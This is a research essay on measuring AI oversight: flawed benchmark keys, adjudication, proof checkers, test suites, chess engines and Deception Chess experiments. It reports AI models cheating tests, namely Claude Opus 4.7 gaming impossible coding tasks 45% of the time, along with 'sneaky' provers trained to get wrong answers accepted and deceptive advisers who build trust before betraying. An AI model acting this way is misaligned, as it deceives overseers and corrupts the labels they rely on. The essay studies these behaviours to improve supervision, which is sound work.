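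The way its creators selected questions probably made the problem worse. They sent a question to human review only if the leading models of the time had failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple choice. But a model that answers correctly is also marked as failing if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, 19 sound ones and all 5 faulty ones pass the filter, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Any benchmark that keeps only questions that models get wrong will end up with a higher share of wrong keys in this way, and later, stronger models will lose points on those questions.

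Later audits found more faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all of HLE. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks, including HLE's physics questions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, and *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of Arabic benchmarks.

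| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, all subjects | All 2,500 questions | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |
| HLE, physics | The 98 of 202 questions on which a model's answers had all failed | 86 faulty |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | All 50 questions | 30 faulty |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 56 of 70 questions | 21 faulty |
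| MedCalc | 1,047 test labels, by AI auditors | 279 likely errors |
| Arabic benchmarks | 69,168 questions | 3,634 removed |

These figures include more than wrong answers. Many of the repaired HLE questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and the physicists also counted questions that left out a necessary assumption. But some official answers are clearly wrong. One HLE question asks for the ratio of two non-negative quantities, and its official answer is −√2. The model had correctly answered 2 − √2.

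Correcting a benchmark can change scores a great deal. The physics audit raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE's physics questions from 47% to 79%. In the review by Zhai and colleagues, accuracy on questions with a revised problem or answer rose by 30 to 40 points. The order of the seven models in their main comparison stayed the same on the full benchmark, but on the revised questions GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a test in which models turn questions into database queries. Correcting that test's questions and reference queries changed which methods came out ahead.

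### Marking where the error is

An overseer who rejects a flawed solution for a bad reason still gets full credit under a right-or-wrong label. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that allow a stricter test, in which the overseer must also identify the error. They cover medicine, science and mathematics, programming, and the constructed language Lojban, with a small set of legal questions. The solutions are labelled correct or flawed, and experts also marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. Two parties who are both wrong will rarely describe the same imaginary flaw by chance, so the stricter test mostly removes lucky agreement, the (1 − s)(1 − a) term.

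The two kinds of scoring give different results. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions, but was worse at identifying the flaw. The hardest set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through bad reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human programmers in 26%. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is low partly because the programmers disagreed about what the flaw was. This makes the human figure a weak standard for judging a stronger model.

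The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), describes how hard it was to get reliable labels. For the medical set, the team took 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Two clinicians answered each question, with free use of the internet, and spent a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The key or the clinicians may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The team marked these questions as unreliable and reported results on the other 222. Judged by those labels, a single clinician was far worse than the best model at telling correct solutions from flawed ones (0.55 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect).

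The clinicians could also see the model's written answer. After 149 questions, the team told them that the model did badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The nine others, who shared the second role, showed no such change. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a labeller who reads a persuasive answer can adopt its mistakes, so that the labels and the model share errors even if the model has never trained on the labels.

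### Panels, adjudication and rechecked disagreements

Taking a majority vote among several experts removes most independent errors, which PGR tolerates anyway, but leaves many of the shared errors that distort it. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they make the same errors because they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority is still right only 90% of the time.

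Panels also have to decide what counts as an error, and the number they find depends heavily on the rule they use. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of 450 suspicious pairs from the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between AI responses. One AI arbitrator confirmed 191 label errors, at least two out of three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Human experts disagree too. When two physicists reviewed the same question for Ansari and colleagues, they classified the fault differently 29% of the time, and a third reviewer had to decide. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams repair each question separately before internal experts settled on a version, and 689 questions were still unresolved. Even after an earlier revision of a school maths benchmark, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 invalid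 questions that the revision had missed.

Expert time is expensive, so auditors often recheck only the questions on which the student and the label disagree, but this inflates scores. The student with 85% accuracy and the labels with 90% accuracy, whose errors are independent, disagree on 22% of questions. If flawless adjudicators review all of these, they will find that the student was right on 8.5% of the whole test, and its score will rise from 78% to 86.5%. That is 1.5 points too high, because nobody rechecks the 1.5% of questions on which the student and the label give the same wrong answer. In general, the corrected score is the student's true accuracy plus the share of such questions. The copier has no disagreements to review, so its score stays at 100%.

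The repaired labels also favour the student whose disagreements prompted the repair. A second student with the same 85% accuracy but independent mistakes would score only about 84% against these labels. The first student scores 2.5 points higher only because the auditors started from its answers.

The physics audit shows signs of both problems. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and none of the 252 it had passed. They found 143 faulty questions, 95 correct answers that the grading software had rejected, and 12 real mistakes by the model. On CMT-Benchmark they reviewed all 50 questions and found 30 faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the original key at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50, so it had passed at least 16 of the faulty questions, which a review limited to its failures would have missed. Some of these may have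 had a correct key but incomplete wording, so they aren't necessarily shared errors. On HLE's physics questions, where the team dropped faulty questions instead of repairing them, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3. Some of that growth may have come from using GPT-5.6-Sol's failures to choose which questions to drop.

Auditors can't assume the key is wrong whenever models agree on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. Among the flagged questions that were checked, the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%. It's better to review a random sample of the cases where the student and the key agree, along with the disagreements, which gives an estimate of e, and to have adjudicators work out their own answers before they see the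 student's. This works only while the adjudicators can solve the questions. Once the student outperforms every available expert, they can't tell its mistakes from correct answers they couldn't find themselves, and adding more experts doesn't help.

Some labels don't depend on a human judge's verdict on each answer:

- A proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical proof by fixed rules, and a test suite does something similar for a program, though the tests themselves can be faulty.
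- A game engine that plays better than any person can evaluate a move.
- Later events settle forecasts.
- Recorded facts and discoveries that researchers have withheld from the student can settle questions that its supervisor cannot answer.

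## Can a machine checker supply labels that no human could?

Some answers take years to find but little effort to check. A computer can check a proof step by step, run a program on test inputs or repeat a calculation without information about how the answer was found. Labels from such a checker should stay accurate however capable the student becomes, because nobody has to understand the student's work.

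Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs. In Lean, a widely used one, a mathematician or a model writes the claim and its proof in a programming language, breaking the argument down until every step follows from earlier ones by a basic rule. A core program called the kernel then checks each step. The proof either passes or fails, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Recomputation carries out the procedure that an answer describes and checks whether it produces the known result.

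An oversight experiment needs reliable labels for both true and false claims, and this need determines much of its design. Proof checkers and test suites can't always supply both. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal claim is true, but a claim without a proof may also be true. A program that fails a sound test is faulty, but one that passes every test may still fail on an untested input.

### Recomputing the curve seeds

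ECDSA is the most widely used method of signing digital messages with elliptic curves. The curves' parameters come from 160-bit strings called seeds, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to hide a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best account of where the seeds came from was that of Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer three years before anyone found it.

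In October 2026, an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate version of the procedure to test this. The program starts the generator with a time in seconds, reads off 20 bytes at a time, and tries each string as a seed until one gives a valid curve. When the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

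A match is convincing because it is so unlikely to happen by chance. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Trying 10,000 strings for each possible starting second gives 6.3 × 10¹¹ strings, out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible ones. The chance that a given seed would appear in that list by chance is around 4 × 10⁻³⁷, and Valsorda's output contains ten published seeds. Anyone can run the program, without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude found the answer.

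Recomputation showed where the seeds came from but not why the NSA published these ones. Valsorda lists 21 strings that meet all the known criteria. Only ten became published curves, and nobody has found a good explanation for why the other eleven did not. The case also shows that expert labels can be unreliable. Graders relying on Solinas's account, the best human evidence available, would have marked Claude's answer wrong.

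### Verdicts that came before understanding

The seeds took no special insight once somebody had the right idea. In mathematics, machines have now checked proofs that specialists struggle to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released proofs from an internal model, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) puts the number of results at 372 and reports that the Unique Games proof came with a Lean version, and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

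Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two central claims about one component of the proof, and it assembled them from statements scattered through the text. Moshkovitz was therefore using one AI system to understand another's proof, after a machine had settled whether the conjecture was true.

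OpenAI's release also included a way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Experts' expectations would have been poor labels for some of these results. Aaronson and a colleague posed another of the solved problems, about building quantum operations, in 2007, and most people in the field expected the opposite answer.

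Machine checking can also settle claims that humans have left in doubt. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had problems, and the repaired version ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal version passed machine checking in November 2026. The same month, Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

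Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them crash (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that Claude converted existing crash tests into formal statements and proved that the programs cannot fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no test suite could try them all. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, the proof took about 600,000 lines.

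While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the crash tests had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that parses XML. Anyone labeling those programs by the tests alone would have marked them as sound.

These results go beyond what people had done, but they don't show that no person could have produced them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Software engineers can also write proofs like Claude's, although they took years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Whether a person could have done the work hardly matters for an oversight experiment, because it is enough that the supervisor couldn't have supplied the label and that the checker didn't need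 the supervisor's help.

### Hiding the checker's verdict

A collection of accepted proofs is not yet a test of supervision, because a supervisor who believed everything would score 100%. The experiment also needs false claims. And since nobody needs an oversight method for a claim with an accepted Lean proof, the researchers have to keep the checker away from the supervisor. Strong systems must instead argue in ordinary language, as they would have to about a research plan or a safety assessment. A full experiment could go like this:

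1. **Settle the claims.** Researchers take theorems and have a model write variants of each, for example by dropping a condition or tightening a bound. Models then search for a proof of each variant or of its negation. The label is "true" only if the checker accepts a proof of the claim, and "false" only if it accepts a proof of the negation. Researchers discard the rest, because a failed search is no evidence that a claim is false.
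2. **Balance the classes.** They keep equal numbers of true and false claims, preferably from the same theorems and the same kinds of change.
3. **Put the claims into ordinary language.** Someone who knows the field compares each version with the formal one.
4. **Assign the arguments.** In a debate, strong systems argue both sides of the claim. In a consultancy, a single system argues for a side chosen at random. Neither may show the supervisor a formal proof.
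5. **Collect the judgements.** The supervisor gives a verdict and a confidence level using one oversight method. Other supervisors of similar ability judge the same claims with a simpler method or no help.
6. **Open the labels.** The researchers develop their prompts and rules on separate claims, fix them, and only then compare the verdicts with the checker's.

Helfgott's theorem illustrates the first two steps. "Every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three odd primes" is false because of 7, since the smallest possible sum is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Changing 5 to 7 makes the claim true. Both variants look like small edits of the original. If all the false claims were edited and all the true ones were untouched theorems, a supervisor could score well by spotting edits. Researchers can check for this by training a model to guess the labels from the claims alone, without the arguments. If it does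 much better than chance, either it can solve the problems or the labels can be guessed from the wording. Repeating the test with a model too weak to do the mathematics should distinguish the two, because that model could do well only by using the wording.

Many edited claims, like this one, also fail on a small case, and a supervisor can learn to try small cases first. Refuted conjectures are a better source, because specialists failed to see that they were false. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, includes a counterexample to a conjecture about periodic tilings in three dimensions. But there aren't many such conjectures, and a supervisor may know the answer once it is published. A third source is the strong systems' own wrong answers, which resemble the mistakes an overseer will face but may be few if the systems are good at the task.

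The number of claims also matters. If one method gives 75% accuracy and another 80%, it takes about 550 claims per method for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for believing it. Producing that many new results looks feasible but would take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that figure may not include producing the Lean version.

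When a machine checker supplies the labels, the best specialists in a field can act as supervisors, whereas ordinary sandwiching needs supervisors who know less than the experts who supply its labels. An experiment could ask complexity theorists to judge new claims at the edge of their subject, with strong systems arguing both sides, and then use the checker to measure how often the theorists were right.

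### Experiments that come close

Researchers used machine-scored tasks to study weak supervisors well before checkers could handle open problems. In a prover-verifier game, a capable but untrusted prover writes a solution and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. *FindTheFlaws* traces the idea to Anil and colleagues in 2021 and describes how Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI turned it into a training method in 2024, using school-level maths problems with known answers. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

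The sneaky prover is useful for producing convincing false claims, but this training needs the correct answers throughout because they determine which prover is rewarded.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) needed the labels only for scoring, because it did not train its judges, which were language models. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a task, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the judge read the proposer's defence of its answer. In debate, the judge also read a response from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model, which decided for itself whether to agree with the answer and explained why.

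The study used two kinds of task: competition programming problems from CodeContests+, and logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and draw a grid. A program could score both. The false claims were the proposer's own wrong answers, so the proportion of right answers depended on how good the proposer was. To allow for this, the study reports macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of about 0.38.

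| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Score when solving alone (stronger model, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked the answer itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.61, 0.29 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63, 0.13 | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74, 0.65 | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
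| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.68, 0.59 | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.65, 0.52 | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers only the cases where the judge reached the right verdict. Debate helped three of the five pairs by about 14 to 16 points and made no significant difference to the other two. The gap between the two models when solving alone doesn't explain which pairs benefited. That gap was nine points for both the Qwen pair (Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B) and the gpt-oss pair (gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B), yet debate helped only the Qwen pair.

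Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor of whether debate works is how much more accurately the critic classifies answers as right or wrong than the judge does without help. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had little advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. This explanation fits all five pairs, but it came from comparing those same pairs, so it needs a test on new ones. Both failures were also on code, with less capable models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the models.

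In one case, a judge confirmed a critic's objection with a small example. The problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root, but the proposer's program rejected only values of s below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through an input with n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

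In a failed case, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program went wrong at n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. The judge already had the information it needed, so more debate would probably not have helped. In the three successful pairs, further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first message, and the verdicts with and without them agreed 94–99% of the time.

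The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pair shrank but remained significant. Their original prompt encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many correct answers, so part of debate's lead came from a weak baseline. They could see this only by scoring the judge against the labels. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing on a small labelled sample of the target task before relying on debate, which is sensible where labels exist.

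Their pilot work on mathematics also showed a problem with labelling only the final answer. Models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The researchers suspected memorised answers, but the same thing happened on olympiad problems from the preceding few months. A critic could correctly refute the reasoning and earn no credit, because the answer was right. The design with a hidden proof checker has the same weakness, because it labels only the claim and not the argument for it. Scoring whether the supervisor located the mistake, as *FindTheFlaws* does, would help, but a proof that the claim is false doesn't show where an ordinary-language argument for it goes wrong.

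### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives. If that statement differs from the claim the supervisor reads, the label can be wrong even though the proof is flawless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article for a company that sells formal verification, gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina's version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an if-then statement with an impossible condition counts as true, so Lean could accept a proof of the false step.

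FaithformBench found similar silent corrections in every specially trained translator it tested, and the translators that were best at formalising correct statements were the most prone to them. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile but translated only 60.5% faithfully, so nearly a third of those that compiled were unfaithful. Another found that AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for programs. These tools are improving fast. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors" in May 2026, while independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's far larger one in November.

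Even a modest rate of translation errors could distort an oversight experiment. Suppose the experiment has 500 true and 500 false claims, and the translator turns 10% of the false ones into true statements without flagging the change. A supervisor who is always right will then score 95%, while one whom a strong system has persuaded to make the same changes will score 100%, because that supervisor's mistakes match the errors in the labels. Such a match is more likely if the same model, or a closely related one, both writes the arguments and translates the claims.

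People can reduce the problem without reading any proofs. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) came with a file that lists the main formal statements. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The file also lists the axioms, the assumptions that each proof uses without proving them, which matters because a proof that uses a false axiom can establish anything. A reader still has to understand the definitions behind each statement, which can be a lot of work in a new area, but a specialist can often understand a question long before understanding its answer.

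Researchers can also require a proof that the checker accepts showing that at least one object meets a claim's conditions, which would have exposed Kimina's impossible x. To estimate how often the labels are wrong, they can put claims they know to be false through the whole process and count how many come out as proved.

Software has a second gap, between a program and its formal description. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models' descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid this gap because they are about the compiled code itself. What they prove is narrow, though. A library that never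 crashes can still return wrong answers, and the proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V chips, while most computers and phones use other kinds.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests leave out most inputs, and they can also be wrong about the ones they include. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, was once a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the task never mentioned.

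When a checker rejects correct answers, a supervision experiment rewards judges for being too suspicious. If 60 of 100 programs are correct and the tests reject six of those, a judge who is right about every program scores only 94%. A critic who raises objections to those six will increase the judge's score by misleading it. The debate study could have this problem, because its gains came mostly from judges who stopped accepting answers that the labels marked as wrong. But this doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the gains, because they were as large on logic puzzles as on code. A puzzle answer is right only if it matches the target grid exactly, so a correct answer is unlikely to be rejected.

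Researchers can review a sample of rejected programs, including some that the judge also rejected, but this again requires a competent reviewer. For properties that researchers can state formally, a proof is the better label because it covers every input within its limits and doesn't rely on a list of expected outputs, which could be wrong.

### Claims without labels and models that know the checker

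A machine checker can label only claims that someone can state exactly and then prove, refute or run. Even in mathematics, only about a third of OpenAI's October results had formal proofs, and the catalogue quotes the warning in OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". An experiment limited to the labelled third would over-represent results that are easier to formalise. This problem should shrink quickly, since Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and 30 hours in November.

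Faster formalisation won't help with tasks that have no exact criterion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a result or writing code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A machine may be able to test an experiment's code, but choosing what to measure remains a judgement. A checker cannot establish whether results on crisp tasks carry over to fuzzy ones.

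Developers also train models on code and mathematics tasks because a program can check the answers and assign the reward. The strong model in an oversight experiment may therefore have practised extensively on tasks with the same kind of checker, which could distort the results in several ways.

The model may have learned to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. When the cheating succeeds, the checker labels a wrong program as correct. These errors occur where the strong model is good at causing them, so a supervisor who recognizes the cheating is scored as wrong.

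Training may also make the critic unusually good, because practice with test suites teaches a model to find inputs on which a program fails. In the Elasky study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using problems from after the model's training would rule out memorised answers but not skill at finding such inputs. A more informative experiment would compare two models of similar general ability, one trained heavily on machine-scored tasks and one not, and measure how much each helps the same judge. If the gain nearly disappears with the second model, the gain with the first is mainly an effect of its training on machine-scored tasks.

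## Can superhuman game engines supply gold labels?

A proof checker needs a formal claim and a proof, but a chess engine can grade any legal position within seconds, including positions that no person understands. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) says that programs had definitively overtaken people at chess by 2005.

Games also offer supervisors and students of known strength. Chess players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. On the chess site Lichess, the average rating is about 1525, and one player in ten is above 2000. The chess engine Stockfish has adjustable strength. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) puts its 1500 setting at the level of a person who has moved beyond beginner and its maximum, 3190, above the world champion. Researchers can therefore keep the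 same supervisor and raise the student's strength in known steps, which is hard to do in medicine or law. They also won't run out of test questions, because almost every new game reaches positions that nobody has seen before.

### Estimates and exact answers

An engine's evaluation is an estimate. Stockfish searches through many possible continuations and uses a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches. It reports the result in centipawns, where 100 centipawns are worth about one pawn. Lichess converts this number into a winning chance with the formula

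winning chance (%) = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

so an advantage of one pawn is worth about 59% and an even position 50%.

The quality of the estimate depends on how the engine spends its time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared two ways of running Stockfish 16. One gave it 50 milliseconds per legal move and the other 1.5 seconds per position, which is about the same total because a position has roughly 30 legal moves. Against other programs on Lichess, the first setup reached a rating of 2713 and the second 2940, a gap at which the weaker setup should score only about 21% in a match between them. "Stockfish's best move" is therefore a precise label only if researchers report the engine's version and time limit.

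An endgame table gives exact answers. To build one, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, the Nalimov database, which covers endgames with up to six pieces.

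No student can be more accurate than such a table, so students can't outperform their labeller. Some of the table's correct moves look strange even to experienced players, so they can be used to test whether a supervisor can accept a right answer that looks wrong. But the table doesn't cover most positions, which have far more than six pieces. It also labels positions only as wins, draws or losses, so a draw that any grandmaster would hold easily gets the same label as one that is very hard to defend.

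For positions with more pieces, researchers have to rely on estimates. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls engine-based scores imperfect, because chess is unsolved, but robust when averaged over many positions. Averaging does make the scores robust to random errors, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the engine makes every time.

### Chess puzzles in the weak-to-strong experiment

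Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles as one of their three kinds of task. The model read the moves leading to a position and had to write the next one. It got credit only if its answer was the first move of the puzzle's official solution. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisors, another 50,000 for the students and 5,000 for the test.

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero. When student and supervisor were close in size, it could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the students' accuracy levelled off while the ceiling kept rising. (Several small steps up in model size, with each student supervising the next, worked better than one large step.)

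Some large students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model with no puzzle training. These models had already learned some chess from their original training text, which included games between players rated 1800 or higher. A low but positive PGR doesn't show that training on weak labels reduced this existing ability.

The labels came from a chess engine, but they weren't beyond human competence. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the site made its puzzles by running Stockfish 12 on positions from games played there, searching 40 million nodes (positions considered) for each and aiming for puzzles with a single clear solution. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) packaged the puzzles into the machine learning dataset that Burns and colleagues used, with the engine's best move as the label.

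Many people then solve these puzzles. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle, and adjusts both ratings according to the result, so a solver rated 1500 gets a puzzle rated 1500 right about half the time. The two examples that Burns and colleagues print are rated 695 and 2253, and the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used range from 399 to 2867. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that many Lichess puzzles are easy to solve with simple rules of thumb. Strong human players could have supplied most of these labels, so the weak-to-strong experiment tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one on problems that people can solve.

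Burns and colleagues also used the human ratings to test whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones. They trained models on gold labels for easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. This training helped on average across all test puzzles, but on those rated above 2000 the models did about as well as without it, or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because they describe the whole solution while the model only had to find the first move, and puzzles that are hard for people may be easy for a model.

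### When a better move counts as wrong

Recent work has exposed a flaw in scoring by exact match. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether each of the supervisor's labels was right, and gave the student only the labels the network rated most likely to be right. On Lichess puzzles, the supervisor found the right move 6.9% of the time, and the student trained on its selected labels found it 44.1% of the time. The same student model reached 39.9% when trained on gold labels, so the PGR is (44.1 − 6.9) ÷ (39.9 − 6.9), or about 1.13.

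The small network had learned from gold labels for other puzzles in the same collection. Nobody would have such labels for an uncheckable task, so the 1.13 is weak evidence about such tasks. More usefully, the researchers used Stockfish to compare the official solutions with moves that the network favored but the dataset marked as wrong. Stockfish often rated the "wrong" move higher, and 66.1% of these moves led to checkmate. This seems to conflict with Lichess's aim of a single solution, but the explanation is probably that two different moves can both give immediate checkmate, while the dataset lists only one.

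The effect on the students was small. Only 4.73% of the labels they trained on differed from the official ones, and replacing those with the official moves lowered the largest student's score from 44.1% to 43.6%. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by scoring each move on how much worse it is than the engine's best move, so that an equally good alternative isn't penalized.

### Deception Chess

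Puzzles test whether a student finds the right move, but an experiment on oversight also needs a supervisor who has to decide what to believe. Miller and colleagues proposed giving a chess player a much stronger adviser whose hidden goal is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which kind of adviser they have. A deceptive adviser has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and its consequences appear several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible moves.

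In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong tried something similar with people, and *Deception Chess* describes their first game. A weak player, at about 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, played against a computer opponent that the organiser put at 1200–1300. Three advisers, at about 1500–1600, discussed the moves with the player in a chat room. One was honest and two were trying to make the player lose. The advisers couldn't use engines, because they would have been passing on moves they couldn't explain. They also couldn't play out test games to settle a disagreement, because nobody will be able to safely test a plan for aligning a powerful AI system before using it.

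The player won, but at the end thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had given good advice for most of the game to build trust, and the opponent collapsed before the betrayal came. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake. The deceiver also thought the move was good, but argued against it by inventing a danger that the queen would get trapped. The player believed this and avoided the mistake, and an engine later confirmed that the danger was real. Moderately strong honest advisers will sometimes be wrong, so identifying the honest adviser is a separate skill from choosing good moves.

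The player in the second game lost. They were new to chess, their advisers were rated about 1900 on another site, and the computer opponent was again fairly weak. The player correctly suspected one deceiver throughout, but made the decisive mistake at move 22. They were short of time and captured a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder.

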